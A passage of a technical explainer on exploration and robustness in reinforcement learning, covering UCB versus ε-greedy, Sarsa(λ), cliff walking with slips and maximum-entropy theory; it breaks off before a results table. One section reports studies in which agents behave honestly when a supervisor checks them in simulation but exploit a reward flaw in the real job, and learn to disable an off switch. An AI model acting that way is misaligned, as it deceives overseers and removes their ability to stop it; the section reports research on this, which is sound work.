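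The claim that ε-greedy covers a state space badly also has general support. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof by Kakade that such exploration may take exponentially long, but an open grid of 25 or 49 cells is far from the worst case.

Jiang and colleagues also consider the explanation that better exploration speeds up learning in general. UCB does converge faster than ε-greedy on the training task in both grids, and the two explanations could both be true. But learning about one cell in a table doesn't carry over to similar cells, as it may in a neural network, so faster learning along the training route can't by itself improve the moves in a distant corner.

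### Does the best ε-greedy agent lack visits?

The argument is convincing for small ε but much less so for ε = 0.9, the setting that represents ε-greedy in the 5×5 comparison. An agent with ε = 1 would move entirely at random. It starts on a diagonal of the 5×5 grid, and the goal and the test start are mirror images across that diagonal, so it is equally likely to reach either one first. It would therefore pass through the test start in about half of its training episodes. With ε = 0.9, one move in ten is deliberate and tends to take the agent towards the goal. By a rough estimate, it would still pass through the test start in about one episode in five, or about 200 times during training. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that even very large values of ε did far worse at test than UCB or policy gradient.

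At its best setting, c = 45, UCB doesn't spread its choices much more evenly than ε-greedy with ε = 0.9, and both agents choose moves mostly without regard to value. After 10,000 steps, UCB gives a move with 100 tries a bonus of 45 × √(9.21/100), or about 13.7, while the largest reward is 2. A move whose table entry is 2 higher than another's therefore gets only about 137 tries for every 100 of the other. The ε-greedy agent takes its preferred move 32.5% of the time and each other move 22.5% of the time, a ratio of 144 to 100.

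The methods differ in how evenly they try the moves within a cell. Under UCB, once an agent has tried a move, that move's bonus falls below those of the others, so the agent will typically try all four moves in four visits to a cell. With ε = 0.9, an agent does so only 9% of the time. Over many visits, it tries some moves less often than others by chance and does nothing to correct the imbalance. UCB's advantage may therefore come partly from balancing the counts within each cell, in addition to any advantage from reaching more cells.

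Even with the smallest of the ten values of c, the agent chooses actions largely by count for most of training, which probably explains why the choice of c mattered so little. The ten values therefore don't allow a finer test. A UCB agent with c = 0.1 would rely more on its value estimates and might behave quite differently.

### Step sizes and the order of the entries

The step size limits how much each visit can improve the table. Jiang and colleagues use a step size of 0.05/√t. If t counts individual moves, the success of UCB is hard to explain, because the step sizes over T moves add up to only about 0.1√T. This total is about 50 even if all 1,000 episodes last the full 250 steps. If the agent spreads its visits evenly over the 96 pairs on the 5×5 grid, each pair gets about 0.5, which moves its entry about 40% of the way to a fixed target.

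The targets aren't fixed, however. The goal's value has to pass back through eight entries to reach the test start, and each entry can rise only after the one ahead of it has risen. Under this schedule, less than a millionth of the reward would reach the test start. Even at the end of training, a single step penalty changes an entry by about four millionths, so chance differences in when the agent last tried each move would outweigh the goal's value. Yet UCB reliably found the best route from that corner.

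The most likely explanation is that t counts episodes, since Jiang and colleagues use the same schedule for policy gradients, which update once per episode. The step size would then fall to 0.0016 by the end of training, and much more of the goal's value would reach distant cells. But that step size is still very small. Moves are deterministic during training, so the agent could safely use a step size of 1, which would set each entry to its target on every visit.

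Slow learning would also make balanced counts matter in themselves. Suppose the table starts at zero. In a cell that the goal's value has barely reached, each try of a move brings a penalty of 0.04 and pushes that move's entry slightly below zero. The highest entry may then belong to the move the agent has tried least, even if that move leads into a wall. An agent that is still learning would try the move, lower its entry and switch to another, but a frozen agent keeps repeating it. UCB gives all four moves nearly the same number of penalties, so even a small effect of the goal's value can determine which entry is highest. With ε = 0.9 and 100 visits to a cell, the number of tries of each non-preferred move varies by about four around an average of 22.5, which may be enough to reverse the order of the entries.

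Repeating the comparison with a step size of 1 would test this. If ε-greedy still did badly at ε = 0.9, the likely reason would be too few visits. With about 200 passes through the test start, however, it would more likely find the way, which would show that much of its deficit came from the step size. The deficit at small values of ε should remain, since changing the step size doesn't help with a cell that the agent never enters.

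### Sarsa(λ) and the update rule

Jiang and colleagues suspected that whole-trajectory updates explain part of policy gradient's lead over ε-greedy Q-learning. To test this, they trained another agent on the 5×5 grid with Sarsa(λ), which learns a table of values like Q-learning but updates the whole trajectory after each step. One-step Sarsa, like Q-learning, passes rewards back only one move at a time. In Sarsa(λ), each pair of cell and move that the agent has visited keeps a trace, which is multiplied by γλ at each step, and every new error in the predicted return updates all these pairs in proportion to their traces. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.9, γλ is 0.81, so when the agent reaches the goal, the pair it visited eight moves from the end still receives 0.81⁷, or 23%, of the final update. One-step Q-learning needs at least eight updates in the right order before any of the reward reaches that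 pair, and each update passes on only a small fraction.

Sarsa(λ) used ε-greedy exploration, again with ten values of ε and 100 runs for each. The best value was again 0.9. At that setting, Sarsa(λ) did better from the new start than ε-greedy Q-learning and policy gradient, but worse than UCB and with much more variation between runs.

The result makes the ranking of the original three methods harder to interpret. The ε-greedy Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) agents used the same exploration rule at the same setting, but one did much better than the other. Some of the gap between policy gradient and ε-greedy Q-learning could therefore come from the update rule rather than from exploration. The comparison between Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) is also imperfect, because the values Sarsa(λ) learns take the agent's random moves into account and those of Q-learning don't. This difference should matter little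 in an open grid, where being closer to the goal is better even for an agent that mostly wanders.

There is still good evidence that exploration helps. UCB and ε-greedy share the same Q-learning update, so the large difference between them must come from how they choose moves in training, even if the small step size magnifies it. When only ε changed in Sarsa(λ), larger values gave higher average test returns and tended to reduce the variation between runs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that exploration and whole-trajectory updates help in distinct ways and that an agent might benefit from both. The obvious next experiment is to test Sarsa(λ) with UCB exploration on a harder grid, because UCB already finds the shortest route on the 5×5 grid, leaving no room for improvement. If it did no better than one-step Q-learning with UCB, the two benefits would overlap more than Jiang and colleagues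 suppose.

Sarsa(λ) was run only on the 5×5 grid. Its whole-trajectory updates would probably help with the bottom cells in the wind, because one successful trip from there would improve the Q-table entries along the whole path.

### The entropy bonus

The policy gradient results provide little evidence about the effect of entropy bonuses. The best setting was β = 0.1, but performance depended only weakly on β, and the ten values tested included zero, so an agent with no bonus did about as well as the others. Policy gradient may have differed from ε-greedy Q-learning because of its updates, or because a softmax policy is random even without a bonus until it settles on a route.

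It is also uncertain what the bonus rewarded, because the printed formula is missing a minus sign, which is probably a typo. The README for *EDE*, the paper's public code (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu), doesn't resolve this. It gives commands for the neural network experiments but no instructions under the heading for the tabular ones.

With the sign corrected and β = 0.1, random moves would earn a bonus of up to 0.14 per step, more than three times the step penalty. An agent that maximised return plus this bonus over the whole episode would do best to avoid the goal and move at random until time ran out. Many implementations prevent this by counting only the bonus's direct effect on the choice of move in each visited cell, ignoring that longer episodes collect more of it. Jiang and colleagues presumably did the same, since their agent learned the shortest training route.

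### Settings chosen by test return

For the 5×5 plots, Jiang and colleagues say they picked the setting with the highest average test return for each method. They do not say how they chose the settings for the main wind plots, but they may well have done the same, since they also plotted the test returns of all ten settings in the wind.

Choosing each method's setting by its return in the wind, like choosing a saved policy that way, makes the reported returns somewhat optimistic as estimates of zero-shot performance. But it casts little doubt on UCB's ranking above ε-greedy, because UCB did well at all its settings and so gained little from the choice, while ε-greedy gained a lot. If the experimenter had chosen ε by training return, a small value could have been selected, since many values are good enough to find the shortest route, and ε-greedy would probably have done worse in the test.

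A more serious problem is that the best setting, ε = 0.9, was also the largest they tried, so the true optimum may be higher. Q-learning can learn from entirely random moves, so ε = 1 would have been a natural addition. It would also have been a useful baseline for UCB, because it shows what an agent learns when it chooses moves without using values or counts.

### What this wind cannot test

Jiang and colleagues contrast their approach with robust reinforcement learning, where the designer typically specifies in advance which changes the agent should withstand. Exploration requires no assumptions about the kind or size of the change and no simulator that can produce it, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the test environment will be like. However, the 7×7 grid suits the approach because, without wind, the agent can reach every cell if it explores long enough.

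The grid also has no hazards, so a gust only delays an agent that knows the way. This is why a policy that is optimal in still air loses at most 0.23 in the wind. A hole below the route, like the one beside route A in the earlier example, could make the shift loss far larger, and more exploration in still air would not reduce that loss.

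## Cliff walking with random action slips

In cliff walking, the shortest route to the goal runs right beside a cliff. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, use the task to compare Q-learning with Sarsa. Sarsa's multi-step version, Sarsa(λ), did well on the 5×5 grid. The cliff walking grid has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, where the same episode continues. Rewards are not discounted, and moves always have their intended effect.

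The shortest route goes up one row, then right along the edge of the cliff, then down into the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. A route through the next row up takes 15 moves, and one along the top row takes 17.

Q-learning and Sarsa both explore with ε = 0.1. Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning learns the values of the path along the cliff edge, but its random moves sometimes take it over the cliff. Sarsa learns a longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid and receives more reward than Q-learning during training.

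### How the two updates value the edge

Sarsa's update differs from Q-learning's in one term. In place of the best entry in the next cell s', it uses the entry for the move a' that the agent actually makes there:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The name Sarsa comes from the five things the update needs, which are s, a, r, s' and a'.

In a world without slips, the correct values for a cell on the edge, six moves from the goal, are −6 for moving right, −8 for moving up or left, and −113 for moving down, because the fall gives a reward of −100 and the agent then needs 13 moves from the start. If the table already holds these values when the agent steps into this cell from the left, the Q-learning target is −1 − 6 = −7 whatever the agent does next. The Sarsa target is also −7 if the agent then goes right, but it is −114 if the agent steps down, which it does 2.5% of the time.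 On average the Sarsa target is about −9.8.

In the cell above, moving right or down has a value of −7, and moving up or left has a value of −9. Stepping into that cell gives a Q-learning target of −8 and an average Sarsa target of −8.1. Random moves therefore make the edge cell look 2.8 worse but the cell above it only 0.1 worse. This difference recurs in all ten columns beside the cliff, and the combined penalty makes the detour worth its extra moves.

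Other methods share this property with Sarsa. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) compares Q-learning with Expected Sarsa, which averages over the possible next moves rather than using the one that occurred, and with G-learning, which adds an information penalty early in training. Over the first 250,000 iterations, the Q-learning agent was more likely than the G-learning agent to take the shortest path near the edge, because G-learning, unlike Q-learning, optimises for the exploration policy.

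### The slip test

To test both agents under changed dynamics, the experimenter trains them as above, freezes their greedy policies, and then, with probability p, replaces each chosen move with one drawn uniformly from all four moves. At p = 0.1, each of the three moves the policy didn't choose has a 2.5% chance of being taken.

On the edge path, a slip can make the agent fall at 11 steps, ten in the cells above the cliff and one in the start cell, where the cliff is to the right. The agent gets through all 11 without falling with probability 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.757, so it falls 1/0.757 − 1 ≈ 0.32 times per episode on average. Each fall lowers the return by 100, plus about six for the moves made before it. With the 13 moves of the successful attempt, the average return is about −47, and slips that only delay the agent lower it to about −48.

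The exact figure depends on the rest of the policy. If a slip carries the agent up into the second row, going right and going back down are equally short in a world without slips, so a converged Q-learner may do either. Solving the Bellman equation for both cases gives a range:

| Route | Moves | Return without slips | Return at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| along the edge | 13 | −13 | −46 to −52 |
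| one row further up | 15 | −15 | about −21 |
| along the top row | 17 | −17 | about −22 |

The figures for the two safer routes assume that the agent heads back to its row after a slip towards the cliff. Part of the loss on both is unavoidable, because every route begins in the start cell, which is next to the cliff. The two routes' figures are so close that a Sarsa agent with noisy estimates might settle on either.

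Very little slipping is needed before the detour pays. For small p, the edge path has ten more exposed steps than the top row. Each leads to a fall with probability p/4, at a cost of about 106.5, so the extra risk costs about 266p. The top row takes four more moves, and it becomes the better route when

266p > 4, or p > 0.015

The second row needs only two more moves, so it beats the edge path from about 0.8%.

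The converged Q-learner has no coverage loss, so its whole shortfall of 25 to 31 points against the best policy for the slippery world is shift loss, as with the hole beside route A. Sarsa has the same shift loss, but a negative coverage loss offsets nearly all of it, because Sarsa does not learn the best policy for its training dynamics.

Sarsa fits this test well because its learned values account for exploration noise, which prepares the agent for slips of the same kind. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 behaves exactly like a greedy agent whose moves slip with probability 0.1, so Sutton and Barto's training returns are already a kind of slip test, although their agents were still learning. Q-learning uses exploration noise only to gather data, so its learned values do not prepare the agent for slips.

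### Exploration noise as part of the dynamics

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, make this equivalence exact. Let π₀ be a fixed noise policy, such as uniformly random moves, and suppose the agent follows π₀ with probability α and its own policy otherwise. (This α is a probability, not a step size.) They call a policy α-optimal if it earns the highest return when mixed with noise in this way. Finding it is the same as solving an ordinary MDP with altered dynamics,

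P_α(s'|s,a) = (1−α) P(s'|s,a) + α Σ π₀(b|s) P(s'|s,b)

where the sum runs over all moves b, and the reward is averaged in the same way. With uniform noise, P_α is the slippery cliff with p = α. An agent can thus learn the best policy for a slippery floor without ever training on one, provided its exploration noise has the right form and size.

They also prove that an α-optimal policy earns at least as much when the noise is weaker than α as it does at α. For example, the return of the 15-move route rises from about −21 to −15 when the slips stop. The policy may not be the best one at the lower noise level, since the edge path would earn −13 without slips. The guarantee does not cover stronger noise or Gaussian noise added to continuous actions. In the Gaussian case, Shani and colleagues show that less noise can make an optimal policy perform worse.

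What an agent gives up by planning for noise depends on how much damage one random move can do. For each state, they define L(s) as the value lost by making one move from π₀ and acting optimally afterwards. If L is the largest such loss and the agent's value estimates are off by at most δ, then its noisy policy falls short of the noise-free optimum by at most

αL/(1−γ) + 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ)

The first term is the loss caused by the noise, and the second is the effect of estimation errors, which shrinks as α grows because the agent ignores its estimates more often. Without discounting, L is 27.75 for the edge cell in the earlier example and 1 for the cell above it.

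Shani and colleagues give two ways to learn an α-optimal policy. The "expected" version changes the target to

r + γ [ (1−α) max Q(s',a') + α Σ π₀(a'|s') Q(s',a') ]

and updates the entry for the move the agent actually made. With uniform noise this is Expected Sarsa with a constant ε. The "surrogate" version instead treats the noise as something the environment does, and credits the result to the move the agent chose before the noise intervened. For their tabular version, they also update the other moves in the same cell whenever the noise policy acts, because an agent that kept choosing one move might otherwise never update the rest. Both versions converge, and both lead to the same greedy moves.

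The cliff task of Shani and colleagues shows that planning for noise can make a policy too cautious. Reaching the goal gives +1, falling gives −1 and ends the episode, and the first three steps above the cliff give small rewards. A narrow passage connects the two halves of the maze. When the noise level α is 0.3 everywhere, the α-optimal policy stays in the left half and never attempts the passage. Shani and colleagues got better results by lowering the noise to 0.1 in the passage and the two cells around it, but they had to know in advance where a random move was dangerous.

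They then tested the idea with neural networks on five Atari games, chosen because one wrong move can end an episode. All agents were trained with ε = 0.01 and tested with ε = 0.001. At test, the surrogate version scored 12,846 in Riverraid, compared with 9,049 for the ordinary method, and 2,686 in Frostbite, compared with 1,720. It did slightly worse in Breakout. The surrogate version also had a higher average test return than ordinary training on four of the six simulated robots. It was slightly behind on the hopper and practically level on the inverted pendulum.

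These results are from 2018 and cover performance in the training environment with reduced noise. They suggest that accounting for exploration helps agents learn in games with sudden deaths, but they provide no direct evidence that the agents would cope with more slips than they trained with.

### Slips chosen by an adversary

A slip does not have to be random. Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning (2003) belongs to a group of methods that, as García and Fernández (2015) describe them, build the worst outcome into what the agent optimises. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, present a rule that they call comparable to Gaskett's. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with

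(1−κ) max Q(s',a') + κ min Q(s',a')

where κ is the assumed probability that an attacker takes control for the next move. In the edge cell from before, with κ = 0.1, this gives 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−113) = −16.7. Q-learning gives the cell a value of −6, and averaging over ε-greedy moves gives −8.8.

The agent doesn't need to experience an attack in training, because the possibility of one is built into the update rule. But it needs a reliable estimate of the worst move's value in each cell, which it can get only by trying that move. As κ goes to zero, the rule converges to the ordinary optimum. Klima and colleagues also report that the method tolerates small errors in the assumed model.

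*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses a similar formula for an unrelated purpose. It mixes a maximum and a minimum to control errors in the value estimates, and adjusts the weight as the agent learns. This weight does not estimate how often actions will slip.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) formulate the goal behind such rules as a game. The agent picks a policy, an adversary picks the policy that most reduces the agent's return, and at each step the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. Only one player's action takes effect at each step, so the agent doesn't need to randomise to hide its choice, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. In the tabular case with finitely many actions, the optimal value satisfies the same equation as Klima's rule with κ = α.

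Tessler and colleagues' second criterion is for continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. The adversary blends its action into the agent's at every step, so the robot executes (1−α)a + αā. They compare the first disturbance to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight. Under the second criterion, the best policy may have to be stochastic.

On the cliff, slips are about four times as dangerous when an adversary chooses them, because it always chooses a fall when one is possible. The top row then beats the edge path from a slip rate of about 0.4%, instead of 1.5% with random slips. At 10%, the edge path has about 2.2 falls per episode and a return near −240. The adversary also changes which detour is best at this rate. The top row is now clearly better than the second row, where two successive downward slips cause a fall and happen often enough to lower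 the return.

Tessler and colleagues tested neural network versions on simulated robots and found that the agents withstood abrupt perturbations and changes in mass. To their surprise, the agents also outperformed ordinary ones when nothing disturbed them. They suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training experience too closely. Their criterion with a sudden push is a special case of training against the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to sets defined by total variation distance.

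### Which move the agent records

So far the slips have come only at test time. A Q-learner that also trains with slips may learn the safer route, depending on whether it records the move it chose or the move it made.

Suppose the agent chooses to go right but slips down and falls. If it records "down", it lowers an entry that was already low and leaves the entry for "right" unchanged, so it still learns the edge path, however often it falls. If it records "right", 2.5% of its updates to that entry contain a fall, and the entry drops until the detour looks better. The two versions in Shani and colleagues differ in this way, except that their "expected" version records the executed move and compensates by including the noise in its target.

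In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study the case where the agent records the executed move. They extend the MDP with a rule P_A(a|π,s), which gives the probability that move a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. The rule can describe a slip, a damaged motor or a supervisor who overrides the agent. They prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unmodified world, provided it keeps visiting every state-move pair.

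What Sarsa learns depends on which next action a' it uses in the update. "Virtual Sarsa" draws a' from the agent's own policy, even if a different action is then executed, and converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the executed action. If it converges, its values account for all future action modifications, but it still chooses the current action as if that action were certain to take effect.

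This limitation does no harm when slips are uniform. A slip that doesn't depend on the agent's choice adds the same amount to the value of every move in a cell, so, as Shani and colleagues show, the ranking of the moves stays the same. The limitation matters when the modification depends on the policy.

Langlois and Everitt built a small task to show this. The agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one, and can complete either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real job, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in the real job. If the agent chooses the real job, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation and, if it would exploit the flaw there, aborts the real job with a reward of −3. In all 100 runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real job and tried to exploit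 it, but the supervisor aborted it. Empirical Sarsa learned that the real job gave low reward and chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without interference. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with high total reward, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the real job.

In experiments in 2017, Leike and colleagues found that Sarsa adapted to modified actions and Q-learning did not, and suggested that this was because Sarsa learns on-policy and Q-learning learns off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but ignores the modifications. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's response to modified actions depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit.

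They also ran a task from that set that is closer to cliff walking, in which a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment often replaces the agent's moves with random ones, biased in this version away from the goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid the bottle. In a second task, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it. Agents that take modifications of their actions into account do so even for modifications that their designers would like them to ignore.

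Designers can separate the two cases by choosing what the agent records. If the agent records the move it intended after drinking, the drunken slips become part of the transition dynamics, and Q-learning will avoid the whisky. This doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy, because no fixed set of transition probabilities can describe how that supervisor responds.

### When the protection fails

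Sarsa's advantage in the slip test depends on ε staying well above zero. Sutton and Barto note that if the experimenter gradually reduces ε, both methods converge to the optimal policy, which is the edge path. By the calculation above, the edge path becomes the best choice once ε falls below about 0.8%, so Sarsa loses its advantage well before exploration stops. Reducing ε over time is common, and a Sarsa agent trained that way will do no better on a slippery floor than a Q-learner. To keep the advantage, the experimenter has to hold ε constant during training and remove the randomness only when freezing the policy. The resulting policy takes two to four extra moves if no slips occur.

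The protection also depends on the form of the disturbance. Suppose the test replaces random moves with gusts like those on the 7×7 grid, which push the agent two rows down. A single gust is then enough to make the agent fall from the second row above the cliff. On the 15-move route, the agent falls about as often as on the edge path and needs two more moves. The top row would still be safe from any single gust, but training at ε = 0.1 gives the agent no good reason to prefer it, because the second row is slightly better under random slips.

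## Entropy bonuses and a robot pushing task with a new obstacle

Sarsa keeps away from the cliff because its value estimates include the effects of its own random moves. An entropy bonus goes further by rewarding the agent for acting randomly. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise reward and action entropy together. Researchers had long suspected that the resulting policies cope well with disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove this and to determine which disturbances the policies withstand.

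In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck across a table to a goal. The agent trains on an empty table. At test time, three 3-cm-wide blocks form a diagonal barrier about halfway between the puck's starting point and the goal.

Both agents run soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy method for neural networks. One trains with an entropy weight of 0.01 and the other with 0.00001, which is practically zero. (The main text names a different algorithm, TD3, as the comparison, but the appendix says that both agents used the same code to avoid other differences.) Each agent then runs 100 test episodes of 100 steps, all from the same initial state. The agent with almost no bonus pushes the puck along the same route every time and almost always hits the barrier. The maximum-entropy agent uses many routes and often gets past.

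Since every episode begins from the same state, the variety of routes must come from sampling actions at test time. Greedy evaluation, which Jiang and colleagues used on the windy grid, would have removed that variety. Suppose there are two equally good routes and the experimenter blocks one. An agent that always takes the same route succeeds either every time or never, while an agent that picks a route at random, with equal odds, succeeds half the time whichever route is blocked. If the experimenter also chooses which route to block by a coin toss, both agents succeed half the time on average. Sampling therefore improves the worst case but not the average. In the pushing task, the barrier stood across the direct line to the goal, which is close to the worst place for an agent that always takes the shortest route.

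### The other tests

A peg insertion task is fairer in this respect, because a search algorithm looks for the worst hole position for each agent separately. Both agents succeed almost every time if the hole moves by up to 1 cm. Eysenbach (2021) reports in *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, a plain-language account of the paper, that with shifts of up to 2 cm the maximum-entropy agent still succeeds in 95% of trials, while the standard agent almost never does. Both fail with larger shifts.

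Robustness depends heavily on the entropy weight. In another version of the pushing task, Eysenbach and Levine knock the puck aside in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents trained with various entropy weights all do well if nothing disturbs the puck, so training returns alone give no reason to prefer the largest weight. But only the agent with that weight copes with the larger displacements.

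They also compare SAC with the two methods of Tessler and colleagues, which train against an adversary, on simulated robots whose masses change at test. Over five training runs, SAC with a large entropy weight does at least as well, and it's a much simpler method. A button-pressing test gives less evidence about dynamics. The main text describes moving the box that holds the button, but according to the appendix, only the agent's observations of the button's position change.

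In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, a maximum-entropy policy does better than a standard policy with added Gaussian noise. The maximum-entropy agent moves precisely until it is past these regions, then more randomly, and it often gets around a new L-shaped obstacle. The noisy policy can also get around the obstacle, but the noise pushes it into the penalized regions.

### How the theorem treats changed rewards

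A maximum-entropy agent maximises

J_ME(π; p, r) = E[ Σ r(s,a) + β H(π(·|s)) ]

where the sum runs over the T steps of an episode, p is the transition dynamics, H is the action entropy and β is its weight, often called the temperature. The proof uses β = 1. It starts with an adversary that changes the rewards, because changes in dynamics can later be rewritten in that form.

With a single decision, the adversary may replace r with any reward r̃ that satisfies

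log Σ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions. Here ε is the adversary's budget and has nothing to do with ε-greedy exploration. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a slot machine that has two arms, paying 2 and 1. Suppose the budget is log 2, about 0.69, which is the smallest that leaves the original rewards in the set. The maximum-entropy policy pulls the first arm 73% of the time. The worst the adversary can do to it is to make both arms pay 1.62. An agent that always pulls the first arm does worse, because the adversary can cut that arm to 1.31 and make up for it by raising the arm the agent never pulls.

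In general, a policy's worst-case return is its maximum-entropy objective minus ε, so for a given budget the same policy maximizes both. The published theorem leaves out the "minus ε". This omission doesn't affect which policy is best when the rewards change, but it causes problems when the dynamics change.

### From changed rewards to changed dynamics

The second half of the proof requires every reward to be positive. The return under changed dynamics p̃ equals an average over training trajectories, with each trajectory's return weighted by its probability under p̃ divided by its probability under the training dynamics p. Taking logarithms turns these weights into a penalty of log p − log p̃ at each step. Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) then gives a lower bound in which the average of log r replaces the logarithm of the total reward.

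In this form, changing the dynamics amounts to changing a reward that depends on the action and the next state. The argument about rewards therefore applies again, but this time the entropy is that of the action and the next state together. One part of it is the action entropy that the agent already maximises. The other part goes into what Eysenbach and Levine call the pessimistic reward:

r̄(s,a,s') = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H[s'|s,a]

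The last term measures how unpredictable the next state is. To define the uncertainty set, they use the divergence

d(p, p̃) = Σ_t log Σ p(s'|s_t,a') / p̃(s'|s_t,a')

The inner sum runs over all actions a' and next states s' (with continuous actions and states it is an integral). The set contains all dynamics p̃ whose divergence, averaged over the agent's training trajectories, is at most ε. The adversary can spend this budget on a large change in a few states or a small change in many. For all dynamics in the set, the theorem states that

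min J_ME(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J_ME(π; p, r̄) + log T )

A policy with a high maximum-entropy objective on r̄ in training should therefore keep a high return on r under any of these dynamics.

Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy training is robust with respect to a different reward from the one it trains on. To protect r, an experimenter has to train on r̄, which depends on the dynamics and may be hard to estimate unless the randomness is the same everywhere. If the training dynamics are deterministic, an ordinary maximum-entropy agent protects exp(T × training reward). Few people would want to protect that reward in the grids of Jiang and colleagues, where episodes last 100 steps, because a normal step of −0.04 would become 0.018 and the goal's reward of 2 would become about 10⁸⁷.

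The factor 1/T also makes the entropy term very large relative to the reward term. Over 100 steps on a deterministic grid with four moves, action entropy can contribute up to 100 × log 4, or 138.6. If the largest reward is ten times the smallest, the reward term can differ between policies by at most log 10, or 2.3. The policy that maximises this objective must therefore have an average entropy of at least 1.36 per step, close to the 1.39 of a completely random policy. Eysenbach and Levine say that robustness requires a relatively large entropy weight, but they trained their pushing agent on the ordinary reward with a weight of 0.01. The theorem may suggest why the agent got around the barrier, but it doesn't guarantee that it would.

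### The guarantee on a grid with slips

Suppose that every move succeeds in training, and that at test the agent lands somewhere other than the intended cell with probability q. For each of the four moves, the ratio p/p̃ is 1/(1−q) at the intended cell and zero everywhere else. The divergence per step is therefore

log( 4/(1−q) ) = log 4 − log(1−q)

Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on ε to show that the uncertainty set isn't trivially small. The bound is T times the policy's average action entropy, which is at most log 4 per step with four moves. The training dynamics already have a divergence of log 4 per step, so the bound certifies them only if the agent moves completely at random. Any slip probability above zero raises the divergence above log 4, so the bound certifies no slips, however large the entropy weight.

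The paper also gives an exact expression for ε, which adds a second term to the action entropy:

ε = T × E[ −log p̃(s'|s,a) + H(π(·|s)) ]

Here p̃ is the adversary's best choice, and the next states come from the training dynamics. If that choice included slips, the first term would be positive and ε might exceed T log 4. But the appendix writes the adversary's dynamics as p̃ = p × exp(−Δ), where Δ is the adversary's change, and requires these probabilities to sum to one. Multiplying a probability of zero by anything still gives zero, so the adversary can't send the agent to a cell that p rules out. With deterministic p, the only option left is p̃ = p. The first term is then zero, and the exact expression certifies no slips either. (The appendix argues that the sum-to-one requirement can be dropped, but it does so by taking a term that depends on the action out of a sum over actions, which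 is not valid in general.)

The missing ε matters here as well. Consider an episode of one step in which all four moves earn a reward of 1 and the agent picks among them at random. The left side of the published inequality is 1 + log 4, or 2.39, and the right side is 4. If we subtract ε inside the exponential, the inequality holds for any budget. For a random policy on the slippery grid, it then says that the return is at least

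(1−q)^T × T × the geometric mean of the training rewards

and less random policies get a weaker guarantee relative to their own training rewards. The factor (1−q)^T is the probability that an episode contains no slips, which for q = 0.1 and 50 steps is about 0.5%. The guarantee gives the agent no credit for anything it does after a slip. Whether a slip leads to a hole or to a side cell, and whether the agent knows the way back from there, makes no difference to it.

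The theorem is more useful when the training dynamics are noisy. In one example, the next state has Gaussian noise, and the adversary may shift its mean by an amount proportional to the square root of the budget, but must also increase the noise. The theorem wouldn't cover a steady wind that shifted every outcome without changing the noise, because the divergence would be infinite.

Entropy bonuses may still work on slippery grids. Eysenbach's informal explanation is that the agent's random moves let it practise recovering from disturbances. This resembles the equivalence Shani and colleagues proved between uniform exploration noise and slips, but the match isn't exact because a maximum-entropy agent chooses where to act randomly.

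### The most likely action under noise

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, test whether the benefit of training with an entropy bonus remains when the agent takes the policy's most likely action instead of sampling, as in greedy evaluation. They also measure robustness differently, by how often the agent avoids failure rather than by how much return it keeps.

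The explanation starts from a cliff grid with a fence that removes any move into the cliff. An agent beside the cliff has three moves instead of four, so its entropy there is at most log 3 (about 1.10) instead of log 4 (about 1.39). With an entropy weight of 4, a step beside the cliff can reduce the bonus by up to 1.15, while an extra step elsewhere lowers the reward by 1, so detours start to become worthwhile. As the weight increases, the most likely route moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target.

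Most real tasks have no fence, so Massiani and colleagues replace it with a penalty for entering the cliff. They prove that above some finite penalty, the policy's most likely actions avoid failure wherever possible. But the required penalty depends on the entropy weight. In their grid, an agent that has fallen still collects entropy bonuses at the bottom, so any fixed penalty is too small once the weight is large enough.

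They then train SAC without noise on two simulated robots. One balances a pendulum and earns more reward by leaning towards 40°, an angle it cannot hold. The other is the one-legged hopper. At test time, they add random noise to every action. The table gives the share of episodes without failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 episodes each.

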